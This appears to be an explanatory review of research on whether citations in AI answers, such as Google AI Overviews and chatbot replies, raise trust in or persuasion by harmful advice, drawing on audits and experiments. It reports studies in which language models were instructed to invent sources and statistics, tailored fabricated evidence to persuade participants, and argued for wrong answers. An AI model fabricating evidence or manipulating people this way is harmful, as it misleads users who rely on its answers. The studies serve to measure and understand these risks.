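# Do source citations make harmful AI answers more persuasive or more trusted?

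## What a cited AI answer is, and what the question asks

A citation in an AI answer is a marker or link that points to a source, usually a web page. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude add citations to many of their answers after a web search. Google does the same in AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. A reader who doubts a statement can open the source and check it. But citations also look like evidence to readers who don't check them. This matters most when the answer is harmful, because the links may make harmful advice more convincing.

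Whether citations have this effect, and how large it is, are empirical questions about three separate outcomes. Readers may rate a cited answer as more accurate, come to believe it, or do what it recommends. Evidence of one outcome does not establish the others.

### How an assistant produces a cited answer

A large language model writes the answer. It is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training. To get a cited answer, developers add a search. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. When a user asks a question, a retrieval system, which can be an ordinary search engine, finds documents likely to contain parts of the answer. The system then combines the question and the documents into a single prompt and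 instructs the model to write an answer based on them. It also inserts citations, each linking a statement to one or more sources that should support it.

Google's guide for website owners describes query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several related searches. A question about a lawn full of weeds might also trigger searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. With the web search tool that OpenAI offers to developers, a model can run a search, open a page and look for a passage within it. Its answers include inline citations by default. Products vary more in how they display the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine assistants in July 2025. All nine placed references inside the text, and most also added a sidebar or a footer. The reader typically sees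 a number, an icon or a site's address, and has to click to see the page itself.

An answer is grounded if the model wrote it from retrieved documents and those documents support it. A cited answer is any answer with citations. The procedure above is meant to make every cited answer grounded, but it can fail at each step.

Retrieval can return a page on the right topic that does not address the point at issue. The model can also draw on its training instead of the pages it received. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note that developers have had limited success in making models write only from the supplied documents. A statement that came from training still gets a link, and the linked page may not mention it or may contradict it. The same mismatch occurs when the model misreads a page. Google acknowledges in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that its systems may misinterpret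 web content or miss context, although it maintains that AI Overviews generally do not make things up in the way other AI products might.

An AI system may also add links after it has written the answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the resulting AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews that cited no source scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as overviews that cited some (40.4% against 39.2% of the available points). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it, that the model may rely mostly on its training, or that the web pages themselves may be out of date or lack consensus. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

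A language model can invent a source by writing a reference the way it writes any other text, producing a plausible title, author and web address without looking anything up. A system that copies its links from search results is much less likely to do this. But real pages can disappear later, and a reader who clicks on a dead link cannot easily tell whether the page was removed or never existed.

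### Four relations between a source and a harmful claim

For any harmful claim with a citation attached, the source may support the claim, contradict it, be irrelevant to it, or not exist.

A source that supports a harmful claim may be wrong, or may be a joke. Google's system once advised people to put glue on pizza because it treated sarcastic material from the internet as serious. It is harder to excuse an answer that contradicts its source. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) recount a case found by University of Washington researchers, in which Google's AI stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found that risk in women who opted out of an abortion. A source can also be irrelevant to the claim, even if it is about the same topic. Agnoli and colleagues give the example of a parent who asked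 whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview instructed the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction. Other cited sources do not exist. Aral and colleagues mention two AI search engines that confidently explained a fictitious "theory of social echoes" and supplied bogus references for it.

Several of these can occur in one answer. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google in December 2025 who had won a boxing match scheduled for later that night. The AI Overview named a winner and cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made the claim. It therefore makes sense to judge citation support for each claim and its link, not for the whole answer. Auditors also need finer labels than these four. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*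 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) separates explicit support from support in vaguer terms and adds a label for claims on which the cited sources disagree. It has no label for nonexistent sources, which makes sense for a product that takes its links from an index of real pages.

A cited page can support a claim that is false. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how well the overview met the physicians' criteria. Automated graders scored both measures. Among shorter questions the correlation was weak (0.06). Neither correlation is evidence that a reader who confirms a citation learns much about whether the advice is sound.

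### Two kinds of harmful answer

Some answers harm the person who follows them because the advice is wrong. On HealthBench, the set of test questions that Agnoli and colleagues used, an answer loses points if it recommends taking a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing a dose. Following that advice risks serious bleeding.

Other answers are accurate but help someone hurt another person. For example, a correct explanation of how to find a private individual's home address is as useful to a stalker as it is to an old friend.

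Citing a good source can protect a reader from wrong advice, because someone who opens the page and finds that it contradicts the answer has a reason not to follow it. When the answer is accurate and the reader wants to use it to harm someone, checking the source doesn't protect the victim, since the reader only learns that the method works. The source may also include details that the answer left out. Such a citation adds information as well as credibility, so an experiment that compares the answer with and without it measures the effects of both together.

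### From believing to acting

Researchers use the word "trust" for several outcomes. *Perceived credibility* is how accurate and believable a reader rates an answer. *Trust* is a reader's stated willingness to depend on the answer or on the system that produced it. *Persuasion* is a change in belief or attitude that a message causes, which researchers measure against a control group or the reader's earlier rating. *Reliance* is adopting the AI's answer as one's own, for instance by submitting it in a quiz, and *overreliance* is doing so when the answer is wrong. *Uptake* is acting on the answer outside the questionnaire, for instance by swallowing a second tablet or skipping a visit to the doctor.

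Studies do not always label their measures according to these distinctions. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report that reference links raised trust in AI answers. They measured trust by agreement with five statements, including that the response is accurate, believable and complete, so their measure mostly reflects perceived credibility. Li and Aral also asked whether participants would share the response with a friend, which is closer to behavior but still a stated intention.

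One of these outcomes can rise without changing the next. A reader who already believed the claim may rate a cited version as more credible without any change in belief. Another may find an answer well sourced and still disagree with it. Reliance in a quiz requires nothing further of the reader, whereas uptake can require money, effort or a prescription, and a pharmacist or spouse may object. If links raise an answer's average rating from 4.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, behavior changes only among readers whose ratings cross the threshold at which they would act. That could be many people for a trivial decision and almost nobody for a frightening one.

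People may also act on an answer they rate as mediocre because they are in a hurry or have no one else to ask. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, can lead people to rely on an answer without considering whether it is credible.

### The quantity of interest

The effect in question is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(a person acts on a harmful answer shown with citations) − P(a person acts on the same answer shown without them)

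The comparison is between two versions of an answer with the same claim, wording, length and tone, one with citations and one without. If people are randomly assigned to a version, any difference in how many act on the answer, beyond sampling error, is due to the citations. Even an increase of one percentage point would mean that 10,000 more people act on a harmful answer for every million who see it.

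Comparing an assistant that searches the web with one that does not cannot isolate the effect of citations, because search changes the content and accuracy of answers as well as adding links. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions. The one with search gives harmful answers to 50 people, of whom 30% act on them, so 15 people come to harm. The one without search gives harmful answers to 100 people, of whom 25% act on them, so 25 come to harm. The system with search is safer overall, even though a person who receives a harmful answer from it is more likely to act on it. The difference between 30% and 25% cannot be attributed to the links, because the two systems made different mistakes in different words. Li and Aral similarly object that the results of earlier experiments that assigned people to different search tools could reflect either the AI or the different information each tool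 supplied. The comparison is still useful to a company or regulator that wants to know which product is safer overall.

The effect can also be negative, since citations make it possible to check. Suppose that 20% of people would act on a certain piece of wrong advice without links. With links, those who do not open the source act 25% of the time, and those who open it and find a contradiction act 5% of the time. If a share *c* of readers opens the source, the effect in percentage points is 5(1 − *c*) − 15*c*, or 5 − 20*c*. It reaches zero when a quarter of readers check. Below that share the citations do net harm, and above it they protect people. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the sum assumes that those who check would otherwise have acted as often as everyone else. In practice they are probably more doubtful to begin with.)

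Whether a cited page supports the claim should change the citation's effect only for readers who open it. To readers who never click, a supporting page, a contradicting page and an invented one look much alike, apart from whatever the site's name suggests. Readers who do click may notice a contradiction or a dead link. An irrelevant page is harder to detect, because the reader has to search all of it to establish that the claim is missing. If the page supports the harmful claim, checking it can leave the reader more convinced.

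### How many people see such answers

Exposure to AI answers in Google search has grown quickly. In 2024 Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in the seven countries where AI Overviews were then available. AI results appeared for 51% of health queries and 1% of Covid queries. Aral and colleagues ran an identical set of queries in 2024 and again in 2025, by which time AI Overviews had reached 229 countries. In 2025, 58% of health queries and 66% of Covid queries worldwide returned an AI answer. In the original seven countries, the health share rose by 42% from its 2024 level, which puts it at about 72%. Since the queries were the same in both years, the increase reflects Google's decisions or technology, not changes in what people searched for. Aral and colleagues link the Covid increase to the change of administration in the United States, though their evidence is mainly the timing.

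More recent audits give very different percentages, largely because they use different queries. Xu and colleagues followed trending searches in March and April 2026, more than half of them about sports, and found AI Overviews on 13.7%. The share was 26.6% for trending health searches, based on only 278 queries, and 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a sample of ordinary user queries from December 2025. For health questions, Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, report roughly 90% for common conditions in May 2026, but roughly 42% for traditional Chinese medicine. Agnoli and colleagues got an overview for 96.4% of their questions in September, though these averaged 44 words, longer than typical searches. Someone who types a full question about a common illness into Google will now probably get an AI answer.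 Google handles over a billion health searches a day, according to Zha and Chang.

Most of these answers carry citations. Aral and colleagues found that 92% of AI answers on subjects other than Covid had references, but only 50% of those on Covid did. Agnoli and colleagues found no sources in 9.4% of health overviews, and in 17.6% of those that answered high-risk questions. That pattern was much weaker among short questions.

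It is harder to establish how many of the answers are harmful. For 2,065 of the questions in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, physicians had named in advance a specific inaccurate or potentially dangerous statement that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such statement. This rate applies to questions where doctors could foresee a particular mistake, so it shouldn't be extended to health searches in general. It also covers only wrong advice. There is no comparable count for accurate information that helps someone hurt others, and AI Overviews may be a poor place to look for one, since Google tries to keep them from appearing on dangerous topics.

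## How references change the persuasiveness of a message

Researchers have tested whether people believe a message more readily when it names its sources since at least the 1950s. They give two groups the same text, often a speech in the early studies, and remove the source names from one version. This is nearly the comparison set out above, except that the experiments usually measure opinions, intentions or ratings of credibility. They are therefore much more informative about persuasion and perceived credibility than about uptake.

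### Why a reference might persuade

Psychologists usually explain the effect of a reference with dual-process models, which distinguish careful reading from the use of shortcuts. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in 1986. Its key variable is elaboration, or how much a person thinks about the issue while taking in the message. People elaborate more when the topic affects them and when they know something about it. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also distinguishes examining the content from applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right", and it allows a reader to do both at once.

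In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe describes many experiments in which good arguments gained a larger advantage over poor ones when people had reason to think harder, a result that fits these models well.

Suppose an answer tells someone who missed a dose of warfarin to take two tablets, and links to a hospital's website. A reader who gives the answer little thought takes the link as a sign that evidence exists and finds the advice more convincing. A reader who thinks harder may open the page and lose confidence in the advice if the page contradicts it.

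This kind of scrutiny takes knowledge as well as motivation. Someone frightened about a missed dose has good reason to think hard about the answer, but if they know nothing about blood thinners, they may still have to judge it by the hospital's name.

S. Shyam Sundar's MAIN model (2008) applies the idea of mental shortcuts to interfaces. The name stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four kinds of feature that a medium can offer. Each can bring to mind a rule of thumb about credibility. For instance, a visible sign that a machine selected the content may make users think that machines are impartial. Links are a navigability feature, and users can notice them without following them. This implies that numbered markers, site icons or a sidebar of pages could each change how credible a harmful answer seems, even if the sources stay the same.

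Lucassen and Schraagen's 3S model describes three groups of features that people use to judge information online, as summarized by Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*. Semantic features concern the accuracy of the information, and judging them takes knowledge of the subject. Surface features concern presentation, such as length, writing style, pictures and references, and judging them takes general skill in handling information. Source features concern the author. A reader with no medical training can hardly judge whether the warfarin advice is accurate, which leaves presentation and authorship. A citation affects both, because it is visible on the page and names an institution that had no part in writing the answer. The model therefore gives a reason to expect citations to matter most to readers who know least about the subject.

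### Naming sources in human-written messages

O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, statistically averaged the results of the available experiments in a meta-analysis. To be included, an experiment had to compare a message that identified the sources of at least some of its information with one that gave the same information without identifying its sources. In Cathcart's 1955 study, a typical early example, one version of a speech named the person or document quoted and gave the place and date, while the other left the evidence unattributed.

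O'Keefe found 23 usable comparisons with 5,358 participants. In ten of them, the experimenters changed something else along with the citations. In the other 13, with 2,106 participants, only the citations differed, and naming sources had a small positive effect on persuasion (*r* = .073, 95% confidence interval .018 to .128). At that size, a randomly chosen person who got the sources would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't roughly 54% of the time, compared with 50% if sources had no effect. The average correlation in the ten mixed comparisons was .050, with a confidence interval that included zero, so there is no sign that changing several features at once persuades people more.

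Only four comparisons, with 553 participants, isolate the effect of citations on credibility. The average effect was *r* = .169 (.028 to .311), or roughly 60% by the same conversion. Citations seem to have raised credibility ratings more than they changed opinions, though with so few studies the difference could be due to chance.

A reference may strengthen the particular argument it is attached to, with the speaker's improved reputation as a side effect. O'Keefe raised this possibility after examining another explanation, that citing sources makes a speaker look better informed and so more believable. If that were the reason, speakers with poor reputations should gain the most. O'Keefe did not find this pattern in studies that varied the speaker's reputation, although the evidence was limited and most of the studies had changed other features too.

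This matters for AI answers because AI often starts with a poorer reputation than human writers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys several experiments in which people judged the same text less persuasive, or its author less competent, when it was labelled as AI-written. In one, by Böhm and colleagues, the label lowered ratings of competence but didn't change people's intention to use or share the advice. If citations work by improving the author's reputation, they could help an AI system more than a respected human writer. Trust ratings would be a poor guide to whether people changed their minds if citations instead work by strengthening the argument itself.

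Most of the experiments that O'Keefe reviewed cited people or documents that audiences were likely to respect. Two tested weak sources, with conflicting results. Luchok and McCroskey's results (1978) suggested that citing poor sources was worse than citing none, which is consistent with audiences examining references. In Cronin's study (1972), citing even low-credibility sources worked better than citing none, so audiences may simply notice that references are present. That leaves the effect of weak sources unclear in AI search, where a link may lead to a satirical post. The older results apply better to a harmful claim that links to a respected site, at least when readers don't open the page, since participants in those studies generally could not look up a source while they listened or read.

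O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, returned to this evidence and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new experiment would plausibly fall. The interval for naming sources runs from −.112 to .251, so in some settings naming sources would make a message less persuasive. They also calculated intervals for 29 other message design choices. The amount of evidence in a message had a larger average effect (*r* = .225 across 31 studies), and its interval, from .040 to .395, stayed above zero. Only one other choice had an interval that stayed above zero. On these averages, someone who wants to convince readers of a falsehood would gain more by adding evidence than by naming sources for the evidence already there, though web search can supply an assistant with both.

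### Scientific references in false stories

O'Keefe's averages do not separate true messages from false ones. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four online experiments in the United States that used only false stories. They had 532, 472, 605 and 382 participants, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. In the first two, people read about the "Valza Virus", a fictional virus that a government laboratory had supposedly created and covered up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities and described their laboratory studies, while the other attributed the story to activists. The other two experiments used material from real websites claiming that genetically modified food causes tumors.

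Participants then rated the article from 1 to 5 on six descriptions, including "probably true", "credible" and "convincing". O'Brien and colleagues call the result "belief", although it partly measures perceived credibility.

The version with scientists scored higher in all four experiments, by 3.79 to 3.38 in the first. The overall difference was 0.43 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). By the same calculation as before, a reader of the scientific version would rate the story higher than a reader of the activist version about 62% of the time, well above O'Keefe's 54%. But the activist version also had a source, one that many readers may distrust, and its style was different. The 62% figure measures the advantage of scientists over activists, and it may overstate what a reference adds to a text that had none.

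O'Brien and colleagues expected the references to persuade mainly people who trust science. The table gives their estimates of belief for readers one standard deviation above and below average trust in science.

| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (virus) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
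| 2 (virus) | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3 (modified food) | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

The references raised belief by 0.50 standard deviations among high-trust readers and by a statistically insignificant 0.06 among low-trust readers. Low-trust readers tended to believe the story whichever version they saw, while high-trust readers were more skeptical of the activists. The scientific references removed most of that skepticism, but this does not mean that trust in science made people more gullible than low-trust readers.

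Their willingness to spread the story showed a similar pattern. Participants in the first and third experiments voted on whether a teacher should email the article to a class. In the third experiment, an estimated 78% of high-trust readers favored sending the version with scientists and 49% the version with activists, while about 90% of low-trust readers favored sending either version. In the second experiment, where the vote was about sharing online, the difference between high-trust and low-trust readers was not significant. Participants gave up nothing by voting, but a vote is closer to behavior than a rating is.

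O'Brien and colleagues tested participants' understanding of scientific method with multiple-choice questions, and those who scored well believed the stories less overall. In the third experiment, however, scientific references raised belief more among high scorers than among low scorers. A further analysis traced this to one set of articles, which described a published experiment on mice in detail but did not mention that the journal had since retracted it. Readers trained to look for controlled, peer-reviewed evidence would have found some in these articles. The result did not recur in the other experiments, but it fits poorly with the idea that references work only as a shortcut for uninformed readers. A harmful AI answer that links to a real but discredited study could mislead careful readers in the same way.

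The fourth experiment tested a prompt to think critically. Before reading the story about modified food, one group listed three examples of people needing to think for themselves instead of trusting what they are told. A second group listed ways science had benefited humanity, and a control group listed unusual landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, average belief was 3.23 after the critical prompt, 3.54 in the control group, and 3.40 after the science prompt, which was not significantly different from either. The critical prompt lowered belief by 0.31 points compared with the control group, a little over half the 0.55-point gap between the scientific and activist versions.

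O'Brien and colleagues found no sign that the prompt worked better against scientific references than against activist ones, but they calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference of the size they observed. The prompt seems to have lowered belief in general. Because every story was false, the experiment could not test whether the prompt also made people doubt true claims, which would be a serious drawback for an assistant whose answers are mostly correct.

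### Arguments written by language models

Factual claims are easy to confuse with citations in experiments on persuasive AI. "The treatment works in 75% of patients" is a factual claim, and it becomes a cited claim only when the writer adds where the 75% comes from. In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe treats naming a source, spelling out an argument and giving a specific figure as separate features of a message. In his 2002 summary, he puts the effect of spelling out an argument more fully at about *r* = .14, twice that of naming sources.

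*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) varied claims and citations together. Its 33 participants each completed six rounds on topics such as space tourism. In some rounds they read a short argument, and in others they debated GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For one type of debate, the researchers told the model to use realistic-looking statistics with sources and to invent them where real ones did not exist.

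The invented evidence made almost no difference by itself. Participants moved toward the model's side in 43.5% of these debates and in 42.7% of plain ones, each with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A study this small could easily miss a real effect. Timm and colleagues suggest that the statistics often didn't address what the participant cared about. For example, when a participant wanted companies to report their effect on the climate, the model offered figures on what reporting would cost the companies.

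A combined method did better, at 51%, compared with 32.1% for short arguments by human writers. In this method, several instances of the model exchanged messages privately and tailored invented statistics to the participant's personal details and personality. Noels and colleagues report this as a significant advantage for AI, but Timm and colleagues themselves warn that their error margins are substantial. The method also changed too many things at once to show whether the invented sources caused the gain. Participants did not always see those sources, either. In one published excerpt, the model's private notes attributed a figure of 62% to a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", while the reply to the participant mentioned only "a study".

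Evidence on the number of claims is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model's instructions and counted the checkable claims it then made, so they could compare instructions that produced many claims with those that produced few. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive. Noels and colleagues report that, of the eight rhetorical strategies the researchers tried, a plain request to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and moral appeals.

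Hackenburg and colleagues also scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100 and calculated the share that scored above 50. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can evidently become more persuasive by making more claims, even as more of them are false.

Two other experiments support this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested whether AI's advantage comes from how much information it can fit into a conversation. Constraining the AI reduced its average from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This figure compares whole conditions, so it doesn't show that the number of claims predicts an individual's response as closely. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment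 by Lin and colleagues in which an AI lost more than half of its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts or evidence.

All of these experiments varied claims, or the instructions that produce them, and none isolated the effect of citations. They make it plausible that people respond to how much evidence there appears to be, and a row of links might make an answer more persuasive for the same reason. But a link gives readers no additional reason to accept the conclusion unless they count the link itself as a reason, so we can't use the size of the effect of claims to estimate the effect of citations.

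Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, varied who did the persuading and whether the persuader argued for the right answer, but not the claims or citations. In the main experiment, 888 people earned money for correct answers on a quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a person paid to persuade them or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. The error rate was 37.6% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 44.9% when Claude did. When Claude argued for the right answer, it was 17.6%.

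Claude's messages averaged about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human ones, and contained more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, these words partly accounted for Claude's advantage. Length, wording and references are all surface features in the 3S model. If a study adds citations to an answer and also lets its length or confidence change, researchers could mistake the effect of those changes for an effect of the citations.

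Quiz takers also learned from experience. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers did not decline significantly. After someone had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, their overall compliance was 60.5%, down from 72.6%. Wilczyński and colleagues saw the reverse in a quiz game with AI hints, some deliberately misleading. Players followed 459 of 1,373 misleading hints, and those who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at spotting the misleading ones. Age, education and attendance at a machine learning conference made no detectable difference. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, about half of the advice was wrong by design. People using an assistant that is usually right have far fewer occasions to become wary, so they may resist its occasional harmful answer less than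 these quiz takers did.

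## Whether citations raise trust in AI answers

In three experiments, people saw AI answers with and without citations and rated how much they trusted the answers. Two found slightly higher trust when answers had citations. The third found no clear difference, and it was the only one that included advice that could seriously injure someone. All three relied on ratings, so they are evidence about perceived credibility and trust, not about whether the answers persuaded people or whether people acted on them.

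### The same answer with and without links

Li and Aral ran their experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults. They used the answers Google's AI search gave to nine queries, word for word. Five queries concerned disputed policies, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change. One group of 814 people read the answers with all links removed, and another group of 785 read them with clickable links. The remaining participants saw answers with other features, such as colored highlighting of doubtful statements.

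Everyone rated all nine answers from 1 to 7. Links raised trust, measured by the five statements described earlier, by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. These effects are small. A randomly chosen rating from the group with links would be higher than one from the group without them about 52% of the time, compared with 54% for naming sources in the human-written messages that O'Keefe reviewed. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger effect than that of links.

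The effect of links is also less certain than the main analysis suggests. That analysis gives the 0.091 points a standard error of 0.020, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person gave nine. One unusually trusting person in the group with links raises nine ratings at once. Li and Aral also ran a check that deals with this problem, in which they reshuffled the group assignments 500 times. Chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one in 3.0% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The trust result implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the true effect on trust could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points.

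Another 842 people read the same text presented as an ordinary search result that no AI had written. They were 0.141 points more willing to share it than people who read it as an AI answer without links. Adding links to the AI answer made up most of this difference. The AI label's effect on trust was only 0.043 points, and it was not significant in the reshuffling check. The sharing result is consistent with the idea that references help an author with a poor reputation, though it doesn't show that the links worked by improving the AI's reputation.

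In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed in ten questions of their choice, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations after each answer, shown as small numbers. They then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The experiment tested a theory of trust that Ding and colleagues take from the philosopher Annette Baier (1986). On this view, to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the car during the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that trusting involves accepting some risk, and that monitoring beyond a certain point leaves less room for trust. Citations give readers a way to monitor an AI system. The theory predicts that having this option raises trust, while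 using it is a sign of doubt. Ding and colleagues also expect citations to raise trust because a citation looks like an endorsement from somebody else.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation produced most of the gain, and the difference between one and five was not significant. On the same conversion as before, a cited answer would be rated higher than an uncited one about 55% of the time. Readers gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, as the theory predicts, but checking may not have lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Their ratings of later answers did not fall significantly after a check.

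Two features of the study weaken the main result. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If correcting for this doubled the uncertainty, as it did for Li and Aral, the rise in trust would still be significant, but barely. Cited answers also took slightly longer to appear because the system had to search for pages first, and the delay may have affected the ratings.

### Whether the links need to be good

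Both experiments also tested poor citations. For each person in the group with links, Li and Aral picked three of seven answers at random and replaced one link in each. They left out two more answers, whose original links already failed to support the text. The replacement link was broken in five of the seven answers and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not significant.

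Li and Aral's evidence supports the claim that one bad link does little to reduce trust in an answer. They conclude more broadly that links increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated, but any other links in the answer stayed valid, so the result is weak evidence about answers whose links are all bad. The data are also compatible with one bad link lowering trust by about 0.05 points, which would be half the benefit of having links at all.

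Ding and colleagues went further and replaced every citation. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got links chosen at random from other participants' questions. The others got relevant pages that a Google search had found for the finished answer, though ChatGPT had not used them to write it. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

In the abstract of the version published in April 2025, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Testing this claim requires comparing answers that have random citations with answers that have none. They report this comparison only for answers whose citations the reader had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.38). But readers who checked were probably more doubtful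 to begin with, so this is a poor test of the claim.

The other published figures allow a rough estimate of how much random citations raised trust across all answers. In the regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 lower, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations. The group averages imply a gain of about 0.26. These two estimates should be closer. If the regression figures are right, the average gain for all cited answers should fall between 0.13 and 0.39, but it was 0.41. Either estimated gain for random citations could easily be due to chance, because it rests on comparing 87 people with 108.

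The study's design gives a better reason to believe the claim. Readers saw the web address behind a citation number only when they moved the mouse over it, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. In the other nine, random and relevant citations looked identical. If the whole 0.27-point difference came from the checked answers, those with relevant citations would have had to score about 2.7 points higher than those with random ones. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with relevant citations would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale.

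The lower score for random citations is therefore probably due mostly to chance differences between the people in each group. For readers who don't check citations, a random one should raise trust about as much as a relevant one. The abstract's claim is probably true of most readers, although the reported tests don't establish it.

### Which readers and which topics

In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among people outside the technology industry than those in it. This fits the 3S model's prediction that references matter most to readers who know least, although a degree is a crude measure of what someone knows about vaccines or tax. Links also raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. The paper's conclusion lists people with little experience of AI among the most vulnerable, but in its results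 the effect of links did not differ significantly by how often people used AI.

Links significantly raised trust on three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. They had no significant effect for vaccines, healthcare, gun control, immigration, taxes or climate change. With about 800 people in each group, the effect on a single topic had to reach roughly 0.12 points to be significant, so these results don't show that people ignore links when they read about health. If links had raised trust by 0.091 points on every topic, only about three of the nine results would have been significant. The effect on trust did vary significantly between topics in a separate test (*p* = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), but the effect on sharing did not.

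Two of Google's original answers were wrong. The answer about inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as tax cuts and higher government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links still raised trust in it. The vaccine answer recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited recommended boosters for a much wider age range, so a 40-year-old who believed the answer might skip one. Links had no significant effect on trust in that answer. These are the experiment's closest cases to harmful advice, but the two answers differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

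Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, suggest one reason why results differ between topics. They asked 21 crowd workers to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, first without information about where the answers came from and then with it. Workers often based their choice on sources for factual questions but tended to dismiss them for subjective ones. One wrote that sources "are not needed for subjective questions". This might explain a weak effect on gun control, which readers may see as a matter of values, but not the result for vaccines. The study also can't isolate the effect of citations, because the answer without sources carried an explicit warning that it had no traceable origin.

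### A dangerous dose with source icons

In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. The user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was either correct or incorrect. The incorrect medical answer gave doses so far above the recommended range that following it would mean taking an overdose. Both medical answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional.

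Some screenshots showed a row of source icons below the answer. Others showed the AI's confidence as a label or a percentage, and one version combined source icons with a sentence on how much the sources agreed. A control group saw the answer alone. Participants had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it on 5-point scales.

Participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63, both between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". Among the screenshots that displayed the AI's confidence, showing high rather than low confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same difference as between correct and incorrect answers. Participants trusted medical answers less than the others.

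Source icons did not significantly change perceived accuracy or trust compared with no indicator. People trusted answers with icons significantly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but we can't tell from that comparison whether the icons raised trust or the percentages lowered it.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Trust no longer differed between indicators, and it was almost two standard deviations higher after correct answers than after incorrect ones. So icons do little to protect a chatbot's reputation once people know it has made a mistake. However, someone who asks a chatbot about a dose at home isn't told whether the answer is correct, so the ratings participants gave before they found out are the relevant ones for harm.

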